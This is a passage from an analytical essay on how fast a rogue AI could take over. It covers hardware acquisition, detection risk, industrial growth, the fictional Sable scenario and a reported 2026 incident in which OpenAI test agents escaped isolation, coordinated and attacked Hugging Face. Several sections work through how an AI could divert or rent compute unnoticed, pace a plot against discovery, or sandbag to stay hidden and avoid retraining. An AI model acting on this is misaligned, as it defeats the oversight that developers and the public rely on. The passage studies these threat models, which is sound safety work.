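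Multiplying the sessions by the hours gives about 20,000 agent-hours, which is an upper limit because many sessions started late or finished early. Tokens are a better guide to the amount of work. The search used 215.6 million tokens, or about 90 days of one person's work at the earlier estimate of 2.4 million tokens per working day. This fits Anthropic's statement, reported by Scripps News, that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this type of analysis. The search needed very little computing. On the same estimates, the chips at Abilene could produce that many tokens in under two seconds if they did nothing else.

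The agents' search was fast and cheap, as believers in a fast takeover would expect, but finding out what the system does was slower. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs, and the function of ART was still unknown when Scripps News covered the case in early October. Searching ten times faster would have saved 19 hours of a project that had already continued for weeks after the search. Gustavo Sudre, who works on genomics and AI at King's College London, told Scripps News that most of the work lies between finding an interesting pattern and turning it into useful knowledge.

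A dispute over credit makes it hard to say how much the agents did alone. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that ART is the same system he had studied for four years without publishing the results. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his team identified the RNA genes next to them more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. His team had used the same published experimental data that Claude's agents later used, and had shared drafts and unpublished findings with Claude while using it for writing and coding. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that many people in the field already knew about these systems.

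Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company acknowledges that other researchers had already identified the enzyme and claims only the pattern around it as new. No established evidence shows that Mestre's work reached the agents. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking it deliberately, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions the case as one reason researchers are uneasy about giving unpublished work to AI tools.

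Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction", but the agents received five examples of reverse transcriptases to start from, and The Irish Times notes that the company did not publish the exact instructions. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out to Scripps News that senior experts in the field had set the agents to work. Choosing a promising family of enzymes and a suitable database is part of the research, and may rest on years of experience that are not counted in the 21.5 hours. If the agents had no such help, they did in a day what took Mestre's team about three years alongside other work. Neither group had announced what the system is for.

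Anthropic's second search, in November 2026, included more laboratory work than the first. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Claude searched 15 billion proteins for relatives of the one that forms vaults, hollow barrel-shaped particles in animal cells. It found candidates in many groups of bacteria and in viruses that infect them. The researchers used laboratory bacteria to produce the candidates and could purify protein from fifteen, of which seven assembled into vault-like particles. The other eight might still assemble in their natural surroundings, but resemblance alone was clearly a poor predictor of the test results. Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, considered the experiments the real advance, because earlier research had already hinted at vault proteins in bacteria.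 Biologists have known about vaults since 1986 but have not yet established what they do.

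## Obtaining hardware without being noticed

A rogue AI needs chips to think, calculate or run experiments, and almost every useful chip already belongs to someone who pays for it and expects work from it. An AI that takes many of them for its own purposes leaves traces, such as a higher bill, a jump in electricity use, or slower results for the usual users. The detection objection is that a rogue AI could not gather enough hardware for a fast takeover before somebody noticed and cut it off.

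### Working on the side

titotal, the physicist who criticised Yudkowsky's nanotechnology plan, applies the objection to an AI that is still running on its developer's computers. Suppose a developer has two models, and one of them spends half its compute on modelling proteins for a secret plan. That model does its official job more slowly or less well than the other, so the developer deletes it. Or the engineers wonder why it is so slow, start looking, and find the plot.

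Weaker performance makes it easier to notice that a model is diverting compute from its assigned work when the developer has something to compare the model with. Detection is harder if the model is far ahead of its rivals even with half its compute, or if every version has diverted the same share, so that nobody knows how well the model would perform with all of it. The loss from diverting 1% would be hidden by ordinary variation in the model's performance, but a plan that gets 1% of the compute takes fifty times as long as one that gets half.

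titotal's other point is that every experiment is another chance of discovery. If each one has a probability q of giving the AI away, and the risks are independent, then

chance of discovery after n experiments = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each experiment carries a 1% risk of discovery, fifty experiments give a 39% chance of discovery and two hundred give 87%. If the risk is 0.1%, fifty experiments give only 5%. Nobody knows the actual risk per experiment, and these figures assume that the risks are independent. They probably are not, since a laboratory with a good cover story may be as safe on its fiftieth experiment as on its second. People may also notice something odd without realising that an AI is behind it.

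In titotal's view, discovery matters so much because an AI that fought openly would be at a severe disadvantage. Unlike AI, people can survive without computers or even electricity, so if they understood what was happening, they could shut down the power supply and bomb the data centres. People could do this, but a government would have to be very sure of the danger before it cut off its own country's power.

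### The rent on ten thousand chips

An AI that had left its developer's computers would have to pay for its hardware or steal it. Renting is easier to quantify. Rents vary with the type of chip and the length of the contract, so the table assumes $4 per chip per hour for 2026, with $2 and $6 as the low and high cases. It counts 730 hours in a month. The power figures use the ratio at Stargate Abilene, where 824 megawatts supply 400,000 chips, or about two kilowatts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment, excluding cooling.

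| | 2,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent at $2 an hour | $2.9 million | $14.6 million | $292 million |
| Monthly rent at $4 an hour | $5.8 million | $29.2 million | $584 million |
| Monthly rent at $6 an hour | $8.8 million | $43.8 million | $876 million |
| Power | 4 megawatts | 21 megawatts | 412 megawatts |
| Share of the chips at Abilene | 0.5% | 2.5% | 50% |

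Ten thousand chips are therefore a small fraction of what a leading laboratory has, equal to 2.5% of the chips at a single OpenAI site and a smaller share of everything OpenAI uses. The 21 megawatts they draw would supply roughly 17,000 American homes, which is a lot of electricity for one customer but would not stand out inside a large data centre. Satellite pictures work well for finding new sites but would not reveal that an existing one had changed tenants.

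The money is harder to overlook. At $4 an hour, the rent comes to $350 million a year, and a cloud company normally wants to know a good deal about a customer who spends that much. An AI that earned the money by posing as remote workers at $10,000 a month would need about 2,900 jobs, each with an employer who expected results, and any chips that did those jobs would not be available for the plot. Stealing the money would avoid the work, but banks and police investigate thefts on that scale.

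An AI that secretly rented 10,000 chips could run many digital workers, but it could not quickly train a successor on the scale of the leading models unless those workers found much more efficient methods. On the earlier estimate of six million digital workers at Abilene, 10,000 chips could do the work of about 150,000 people. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take all of them more than three years.

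### Speed against visibility

More chips finish a job sooner, and they are also easier to notice. Suppose a plan needs a fixed amount of calculation, equal to what 10,000 chips do in a month, and that the work divides perfectly. With n chips, the time it takes is proportional to 1/n. Let the risk of discovery per month be proportional to n^a, where a describes how quickly extra chips attract attention. Multiplying the two gives the total exposure:

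total exposure ∝ n^a × 1/n = n^(a − 1)

If a is 1, speed doesn't affect the chance of discovery. The AI is safer going slowly if a is above 1 and quickly if it is below 1. The next table assumes a risk of about 10% for 10,000 chips over one month, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Chips | Time | Chance of discovery, a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 months | 27% | 10% | 1% |
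| 10,000 | 1 month | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 3% | 10% | 63% |

For large numbers of chips, a is probably well above 1. Many companies rent a few hundred chips and very few rent 100,000, so the biggest users attract attention out of proportion to their size. An AI in this position would do better to go slowly. But the longer it takes, the more likely it is that the developer will train a better model, a rival AI will appear, or somebody will follow up an odd entry in an account. A cautious AI has to weigh these dangers against the risk of using more chips, and could well choose a plan lasting months or years. The detection objection therefore applies mainly to a takeover within days or weeks, which doesn't allow the slower approach.

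### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a fictional takeover that is unusually specific about hardware. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic has trained a model named Sable. Sable has long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and thinks better the more machines it runs on at once. Galvanic sets it to work overnight on hard mathematical problems.

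| Stage of the story | Hardware | How long | Why nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight test | 200,000 of Galvanic's GPUs (the usual type of AI chip) | 16 hours | Galvanic ordered the run, and its monitoring no longer recognises how Sable reasons |
| Spread after release | Customers' machines, plus 2,000 GPUs that Sable obtains by crime or diversion | About five months before the next stage | Customers expect copies of Sable to be running, and people act for it without knowing what it is |
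| Pandemic | Every GPU in the world | From the outbreak onwards | People hand over the hardware because they need Sable's help to find cures |
| Superintelligence | Machines run by Sable, then new kinds that it designs | Begins three years after the test | Too few people are left, and they depend on Sable |

Sable also stays hidden by underperforming. It solves a few of its problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because the proof would attract too much attention. AI in Context, a group that retold the story as a video, quotes this passage in its notes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

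The overnight run uses 3.2 million chip-hours, worth about $13 million at $4 an hour. Sable's hidden cluster of 2,000 GPUs would need 67 days to do as much. In the book, Sable thinks at a hundred vectors, or strings of numbers, per second on each GPU. This is modest compared with the roughly 400 tokens a second per chip in the earlier calculation for Abilene. Over the night it comes to more than a trillion vectors, which AI in Context quotes as fourteen thousand years of human thinking if each vector is worth one word. The unusual assumption is that all the GPUs think as one mind. The book compares them to 200,000 brains that share their memories. A site like Abilene would instead run its model as many separate copies.

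In the story, the 2,000 hidden GPUs run a central copy of Sable that coordinates the others, but they do not make it superintelligent. Sable finds that further training would alter its goals, and it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand without the same danger. It spends the following months collecting money, followers and access to laboratories. It also sabotages rival AI companies, and then has a specialised version of itself design a virus that gives people cancer. Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve them only after three years, and the first molecular factories then take about a week to build.

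Most of Sable's takeover is slow, and the fastest part comes once nobody can interfere any more. The big increase in hardware between the stolen cluster and superintelligence also happens quite publicly. Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as an illustration and only the ending as a prediction. Still, the story includes about three years of waiting, so it is not an example of a takeover in days.

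### Collier's criticism and the replies

In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier complains that they assume AI will climb quickly from below human ability to far above it instead of arguing for this. She counts two sentences about it in their introduction. She also thinks their position implies that the amount of physical compute an AI had would be "largely irrelevant" once it could improve its own code, and that they pass over this quickly. Their policy proposals suggest that they worry about even very small amounts of hardware. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Leading training runs at that time used tens of thousands.

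The remark about compute is only partly right about the story, since Sable needs 200,000 GPUs to become dangerous. It is a fairer criticism of the argument around the story, because the book doesn't calculate how far 2,000 GPUs would get an AI of Sable's ability or explain why they should be enough.

Yudkowsky responded that his case doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. In a later exchange with readers, Clara Collier withdrew her strongest wording but maintained that the book depends on a radical break between Sable and earlier models. One reader disagreed because earlier models in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining. Sable is better at it because Galvanic's engineers added three technical advances, about as many as the reader counted between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The reader granted that reality would probably be somewhat smoother. AI in Context made a similar point in its retelling,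 where Sable reasons in ordinary tokens and runs as separate copies. The group thinks more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario.

The more serious disagreement is about what Sable does after it escapes. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Clara Collier's review, defines the threat as a misaligned superintelligence "capable of taking over the world" and argues that a weaker system that tried and failed would not teach people how to handle that one. Collier quotes this passage and answers that it assumes the point at issue, because an AI could be much better than human experts and still be unable to defeat humanity alone. Biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical that an AI could produce biological weapons like Sable's virus without many rounds of experiments, which would take a long time to set up, though she adds that they might be wrong.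 Sable's virus works as intended on its first release, so the story does depend on prediction replacing trial and error here, even though Sable has months to prepare.

In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the story's pace by saying they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They consider it entirely plausible that the plot could have gone straight from the overnight test to superintelligence if Galvanic had told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. They offer the atomic bomb and ChatGPT as examples of sudden technological change. Both surprised the public, but the bomb came after years of work in very large factories, so it is a better example of secrecy than of speed.

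They also made Galvanic fairly careful, so that readers wouldn't attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that they expect the most reckless real companies to be much worse. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who says a competent company would have caught Sable, but it doesn't explain why everyone else in the story misses Sable too.

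Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds this the least believable part. Intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but always blame human hackers. A plague lasts for years, and nobody suspects that an AI caused it. Kraus thinks this would be unrealistic even in 2025, and much more so in a world that had lived with AI of nearly Sable's ability. He also suggests that cheap, fast language models could search a more capable system's memories, messages and outputs for signs of malice.

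### What happened in July 2026

A real case came seven months after Kraus's review, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolation during tests of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were mostly trying to get a better result on their test, and did not plan or attempt a takeover. The case is useful here because of its size and how long people took to understand it.

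Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises METR and Redwood Research's findings that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another without permission between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents sent 70,000 messages, an average of nearly sixty each.

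| Date in 2026 | What people noticed |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by the agents causes an outage in an internal service |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
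| 19 July | Another alert sets off a wider investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

The agents first got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI took nine days to recognise them as its own, or about eight weeks counting from the earliest signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June alert, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the source for the other dates.

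The agents' heavy use of machines left traces, as the detection objection predicts, and even brought a service down. But staff treated the outage as a technical and security problem, and the people in charge of the response did not know about the agents' messages. A plan that took a week could have been over before anyone understood the traces, whereas one that took three years would have had to go undetected while leaving many more. Once OpenAI understood them, it could begin stopping the runs the same day because they were on computers it controlled.

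The case is weaker evidence about obtaining hardware, because the agents did not have to obtain any. OpenAI had given them computing power for their tests, and Forlini notes that some had a far larger reasoning allowance than the company's customers get. By working together, the agents pooled computing power from tests that should have been separate. The bill would not have looked unusual, because OpenAI had planned to spend the money.

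It is also hard to say how long a real conspiracy would have lasted. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and mostly hid things from the automatic scorer. An AI trying to hide from humans might have gone unnoticed for longer. But OpenAI was running the tests with reduced safeguards and has since devoted much more compute to monitoring. Investigators of an unexplained attack are also much more likely now to consider an AI as the cause than those in the Sable story were.

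### Hardware that people hand over

The best reply to the detection objection is that an AI may not have to take any hardware. If it is useful and seems trustworthy, people will give it more and more, and it can wait. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single site grows tenfold in just under two years. If that trend continues, an AI that kept a constant share of such a site would have ten times as much computing power by the end of that period without having done anything suspicious.

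Waiting is also risky, because the developer may replace the AI with a newer model that has different goals, or learn to read its reasoning. Another AI might also move first, which is Sable's greatest worry once it has escaped. Waiting therefore makes sense for an AI that expects its successors to share its goals or can influence how the developer trains them, but an AI that expects to be switched off next month has a reason to act while it is still weak.

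An AI that millions of customers use also has less to hide. Its owners expect it to run on a huge number of chips, so its power use and cost don't look suspicious. If 1% of the copies' thinking at a site like Abilene went into a plot, that would equal the work of about 60,000 people, and customers would hardly notice. titotal's slow model, which loses half its compute to a plot, would be much easier to catch.

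Such an AI could use this compute only in limited ways, however. Copies that serve customers can think, but they can't easily use the same chips for trial training runs. They also see only what their customers show them, and they need some way to pass results to one another. Widespread use hides their computing much better than it hides this cooperation. The agents at OpenAI used a shared message board, and an internal team noticed their messages in May.

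A takeover need not be secret if people depend too heavily on the AI to switch it off. The pandemic in the Sable story is an extreme example. Everyone can see Sable-mini, a smaller version of Sable, running on the world's GPUs, but turning it off would mean giving up the search for cures. The same could happen without a pandemic if companies, hospitals and armies came to rely on AI so much that they would suffer badly without it. In that case, titotal's remark that people can survive without electricity would be true but not very reassuring.

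A slow and open takeover gives people more time to object. Kraus expects job losses, scams and other visible disruption on the way to superintelligence, any of which might lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity responds poorly to shocks. Events in the months after the Hugging Face attack give both views a little support. According to Axios, OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed its next model, Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. But Axios also reports that these responses came only after a real attack, and that weeks of earlier warnings had not prompted them.

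These replies answer the claim that detection makes a takeover impossible, but they give little support to the claim that a takeover would be fast. If an AI has to wait two years for its hardware, its plan takes at least two years however quickly it thinks, and only the last step could take days.

### An AI that needs few chips

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has a reply that still allows for a fast takeover. He expects the dangerous kind of AI to come from a new approach, closer to the way the human brain works, and to need far less computing than language models do. His evidence that this is possible is the brain itself, which learns a language, a trade and a good deal of science on about 20 watts, so some method of learning must exist that is vastly more efficient than present training. Byrnes also thinks it would take very little further research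 to get from the first version of such an AI that anyone takes seriously to one far beyond human ability.

Earlier estimates suggest how few chips this might take. Davidson and Houlden put a human lifetime of learning at perhaps 10^24 FLOP. At 10^15 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips could do that much computation in 28 hours and would cost about $1.1 million to rent. A hundred chips would take less than four months. A common estimate of the brain's computing is also 10^15 FLOP a second, so after that training a single chip could run one mind at human speed. Nobody would notice a hundred chips in an electricity bill, and almost any university or small company could be using them.

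If Byrnes is right, the detection objection fails for computing hardware. But his argument depends on a method that nobody has found. The brain shows that an efficient method exists, but not that one will run equally well on chips or that small experiments would be enough to find it. There is reason to doubt the last point, because the transformer's advantage over older designs was slight in small models and grew with scale.

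A method that let a rogue AI run a hundred minds on a hundred chips would also be available to everyone else, and OpenAI could use it to run 400,000 minds at Abilene. Byrnes would have to answer that the first such AI could go from insignificance to superiority before others copied the method. That is possible if so little research lies between the two, but it depends heavily on a lead of perhaps a few months.

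Critics of Byrnes usually accept that a superintelligence could run on a hundred chips, but object that it would still have to act in the physical world. If its plan includes new weapons, new machines or a way of keeping the power on without people, it will have to test them, which critics expect to take a year or more even with excellent planning. During that time it would need laboratories, suppliers and people to do the physical work. So even if Byrnes is right that its chips would go unnoticed, signs of what it was doing would turn up in deliveries and on payrolls, where somebody might notice them.

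## Building chips, power supply and factories

Once the gains from better software run out, an AI can become more capable only by getting more or better hardware. Somebody then has to design the chips, manufacture them and supply them with power. An AI that needed very few chips would still depend on power stations and repair crews, so the speed of industry matters for it too.

### Two slower loops

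Forethought describes three feedback loops. The fastest is the software loop, in which AI finds better algorithms for AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML (which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon). The same factories then make better chips, and the AI running on those chips designs even better ones. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

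One cycle of the chip-technology loop takes many months, because a factory has to adopt the new technology and then make enough chips to matter. A new Nvidia design can often go into production right away, but an advance at ASML takes longer to have any effect because someone must first build and install the new machines. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that the loop is also slow because a better chip design, unlike a better algorithm, does not improve the performance of chips a company already has.

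Forethought's estimates for the three loops, which it calls very rough, are as follows. The room for growth is in effective compute.

| Loop | One cycle | Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months, less for adjusting a model | 50% | 12 or 13 |
| Chip technology | many months | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | years | 80% | 5, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

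Forethought gives 13 orders of magnitude of improvement for software in its summary and 12 in its tables. It bases this estimate on much the same comparison with human learning that Davidson and Houlden use for their ceiling on software efficiency. For chips, Forethought expects about two orders of magnitude of improvement from the current way of making them, and six if the chips approach a physical limit on energy use.

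The slower feedback loops are more likely to accelerate than the software loop. Forethought finds that each doubling of research on computer hardware has produced about five doublings in the amount of calculation a dollar buys, compared with Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 for software. Thorstad's figures for chips are close to this. He reports that chip research rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which is just over four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of research. Chip research is the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find, but its returns were still high enough for an explosion.

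With r at 5, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last, but only if new chips replaced old ones instantly and research needed nothing except thinking. Forethought lowers its estimate because AI would supply the thinking but not the laboratories, and because chips are approaching their limits, but it still thinks r is probably above 1. Its percentages also leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

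Chip production could have a lot of room to grow and still grow slowly. Increasing it by five orders of magnitude takes almost 17 doublings, or about 17 years at one doubling a year. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that a software explosion would stall after about three orders of magnitude, and that the hardware loops would then start slowly and become extremely fast later. In that case, the AI would have to wait for factories to be built during the slow years.

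### How long hardware takes now

C. C. Wei, the head of TSMC, told investors in 2026 that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts", SemiWiki reports. A factory started in December 2026 would therefore reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, TSMC's next advanced factories are due to start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028.

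Leading chip factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns with light. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML takes 22 weeks to build and test one and is working to cut this to 15 or 16. A new customer would wait much longer, because ASML has almost no machines left to sell for 2027.

| Item | Usual time | What it mostly depends on |
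|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip factory | 2–3 years to build, 1–2 more to reach full output | construction, specialised machines, tuning the process |
| EUV machine | 22 weeks, plus the wait for a place in the queue | parts from specialised suppliers |
| Power station | 1–3 years, plus permits | construction, equipment, permission |
| Grid connection | varies greatly from place to place | spare capacity, transformers, the utility's approval |
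| One of the largest AI data centres | just under two years | construction, power, chips |

The power station figure is from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and the data centre figure is Epoch AI's.

More intelligence would help most with the thinking this work requires. An AI could design the factory in a day, schedule every delivery, and work out why a new production line was spoiling chips. Finding those faults faster could considerably shorten the one to two years of ramping up, although engineers would still have to wait for test chips to pass through the line. ASML's plan shows that people can cut a delay by about 30% without superhuman help. But concrete takes time to set, and the suppliers of the thousands of parts in an EUV machine would also have to expand.

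Permission to build depends on people. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman suggests that unlimited cheap AI lawyers would make paperwork easier, and that places eager for investment would waive restrictions. He points to how quickly Dubai and Chinese cities were built. This works for a company or government that can build openly, but a rogue AI would have to explain who it was or find somebody to apply on its behalf.

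Some new capacity doesn't need a new building. TSMC is converting equipment that makes an older generation of chips to make a newer one, and an AI could look for more opportunities like this. These are probably the quickest gains in hardware, but they are limited by the number of machines already installed.

### Landauer's bound

Some critics of a fast takeover rely on a limit from physics. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information always costs energy. To erase one bit, a single 0 or 1, a computer must release at least this much heat:

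minimum energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

For comparison, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a 2026 study of how fast an automated economy could grow, describes a current server with eight GPUs. The server performs about 3 × 10^16 low-precision operations a second and draws about 12 kilowatts. That is about 4 × 10^-13 joules per operation, or about 140 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

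But a single operation can erase many bits. To multiply two numbers, a chip uses hundreds or thousands of logic gates, many of which discard information, and it also uses energy to move numbers to and from memory. If one operation erased a thousand bits, the minimum would be 2.9 × 10^-18 joules, and the server would use only about 140,000 times that per operation. Practical chips also need to stay above the minimum, because heat would randomly flip bits stored with so little energy. However, the minimum applies only to erasing. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy, though nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

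Critics argue that a slightly superhuman AI could improve much further only by using far more compute, that this takes energy, and that power stations take years to build. The point about power stations is a good one, but it doesn't depend on Landauer's bound. Even on the thousand-bit assumption, chips could become 100,000 times more efficient before they reached the bound. The bound also doesn't limit how much an algorithm can achieve with each operation. The idea that more intelligence needs vastly more compute comes from how current training methods scale, and another method might scale differently.

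The practical limit on computing is much closer than the physical one. Existing chips will never approach Landauer's bound, so any improvement toward it requires new chips, made in factories that take years to build or convert. Chips could be 100,000 times better, but an AI confined to the chips of 2026 can't use that improvement.

### What the brain's 20 watts shows

The human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. If it performs 10^15 operations a second, the usual estimate, then at 20 watts it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, a twentieth of what the server uses. The server could run thirty minds at that speed, using 400 watts for each.

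Joseph Carlsmith also arrives at 10^15, but he considers anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. If the brain does the equivalent of only 10^13 operations a second, the server is already five times as efficient, whereas at 10^17 it is 2,000 times less efficient. The brain shows that human-level thought is possible on very little power, but this range is too wide to tell us how far chips have to improve.

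The difference in energy use is much larger for learning. A 20-watt brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years, roughly what an American home uses in six months. Davidson and Houlden's figure for training the first AI able to automate AI research is 10^28 FLOP, which would take 1.1 billion kilowatt-hours on the server above, about 200,000 times as much as the brain uses. Hardware accounts for only a factor of 20, and the other factor of 10,000 comes from the number of operations, which depends on the software.

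Shulman uses the brain's 20 watts to show how far we are from the limits on energy. If people captured a tenth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and machines became as efficient as brains, there would be enough energy to run tens of thousands of minds for every living person. The calculation doesn't include the time it would take to build the solar panels.

### Robots that build robots

Chip production can't outgrow the rest of industry for long, because it needs mines, machine tools and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that all of these could grow together in what they call an industrial explosion. Until now, adding machines without adding workers has brought smaller and smaller gains, because machines need people to operate them. If AI can control dexterous robots, factories can produce their own workers. Twice as many factories could then build twice as many new ones, and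 any improvement in the robots would speed up growth.

The proposed doubling times differ widely because they rest on different things:

| Basis | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories that take two years to copy themselves, three quarters of them used for this | about 2.5 years |
| Robots that earn back their purchase price | under six months |
| A car industry converted to making robots | under a year, then months |
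| US data on what industries need from one another | about a year |
| Fruit flies in ideal conditions | under a week |

The first two are MacAskill and Moorhouse's. In the second, a robot costs $100,000 and works five times as many hours as an employee on $50,000 a year, so it does $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it pays for itself in a little over five months. This is a financial return calculated at today's wages, which are high because workers are scarce. If robots became plentiful, their work would sell for less. Buying a second robot also requires a factory with the capacity to make it.

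Shulman recognises that financial and physical returns differ. Companies now spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. If industry is to double in one year, they have to recover most of that cost in that year, which makes capital roughly ten times as expensive. He expects mass production, better technology and the disappearance of wages to make up for this. Because that depends on his judgement of several large, opposing effects, his estimate that doubling would take months is much less secure than his argument that robots could multiply at all.

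In Shulman's account, people would at first do physical work for the AI, which would coach them through a headset and a smartphone camera, because manufacturers make only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year. The car industry makes more than 60 million cars a year, which together weigh about as much as a billion human-sized robots. Shulman compares converting car factories to make robots with the conversion of American industry in the Second World War, which took several years without superhuman management. He thinks robots could be doing more physical work than humans in less than a year.

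### What the industrial accounts show

The most careful estimate comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. These make it possible to calculate how fast the whole set of industries could reproduce itself if robots and chips replaced all workers and technology stayed the same. If g is the highest growth rate the economy can sustain, then

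doubling time = ln 2 / g

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* finds a growth rate (g) of 0.79 a year when factories run around the clock, which means the economy doubles about every ten and a half months. At today's working hours, g is 0.56 and the doubling time is about 15 months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise to just over two years. An economy that consumed half its output would double every 20 months, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than to one year.

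These rates are for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's economy produces too few machines and too many consumer goods and services to grow that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition, using the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size. The first doubling takes 2.4 years even with round-the-clock work, full reinvestment and no construction delays. With realistic delays, it takes about four years, and the second doubling takes about two more. These times are counted from when AI can do all human work, which it can't yet do.

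A simple version of the model shows why the start is slow. Suppose investors put a share s of the existing economy's output into a new automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Let C be the capital needed to produce one dollar of output a year. The automated sector becomes as large as the existing economy after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gC/s)

Even investing 13% of output, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, would take about five years. Investing only 0.1%, about $30 billion a year, would take about twelve. Cutting investment 130-fold only slightly more than doubles the time because the time depends more on growth than on the amount invested.

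A reader of the study suggested that advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck, because a complex industry with long lead times would have to expand enormously. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that builders can make up for long lead times by starting more factories, though he had not investigated this in detail. Doing this early enough would be difficult, because builders would have to start far more factories than the economy needed at the time. If the economy doubles every year and a chip factory takes three years to build, the economy will be eight times as large when the factory opens. For an AI whose aim is more compute, a chip shortage would matter even if steel and electricity production doubled on schedule.

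### Economists' objections

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder thinks this is because they assume AI won't be able to do all human work. His example is a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to US output over ten years, which in effect assumed that AI's abilities would stay at their 2023 level. The criticism is fair if the estimate is used to predict the effects of full automation, but full automation may be a long way off, especially for physical work.

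One objection is that some tasks will be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because everyone whose job has been automated can move to the remaining tasks. Amdahl's formula gives the same limit when p = 0.95. Twentyfold growth would be more than enough for a takeover, but retraining most of the workforce would take time, and the AI would depend on people's work throughout.

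Another objection to fast growth is that nobody would buy so much, though this applies more to growth under human control than to growth after an AI takeover. As one reader of the study put it, consumers don't want a new car every other day. But governments in an arms race might want almost unlimited production, and an AI that had taken control would not need customers.

Resources look like a smaller obstacle. Mining is about 1% of output in Binder's model, so even much poorer ores would hardly slow growth. Oil is the exception, since building an economy four times as large by present methods would use up most of the reserves.

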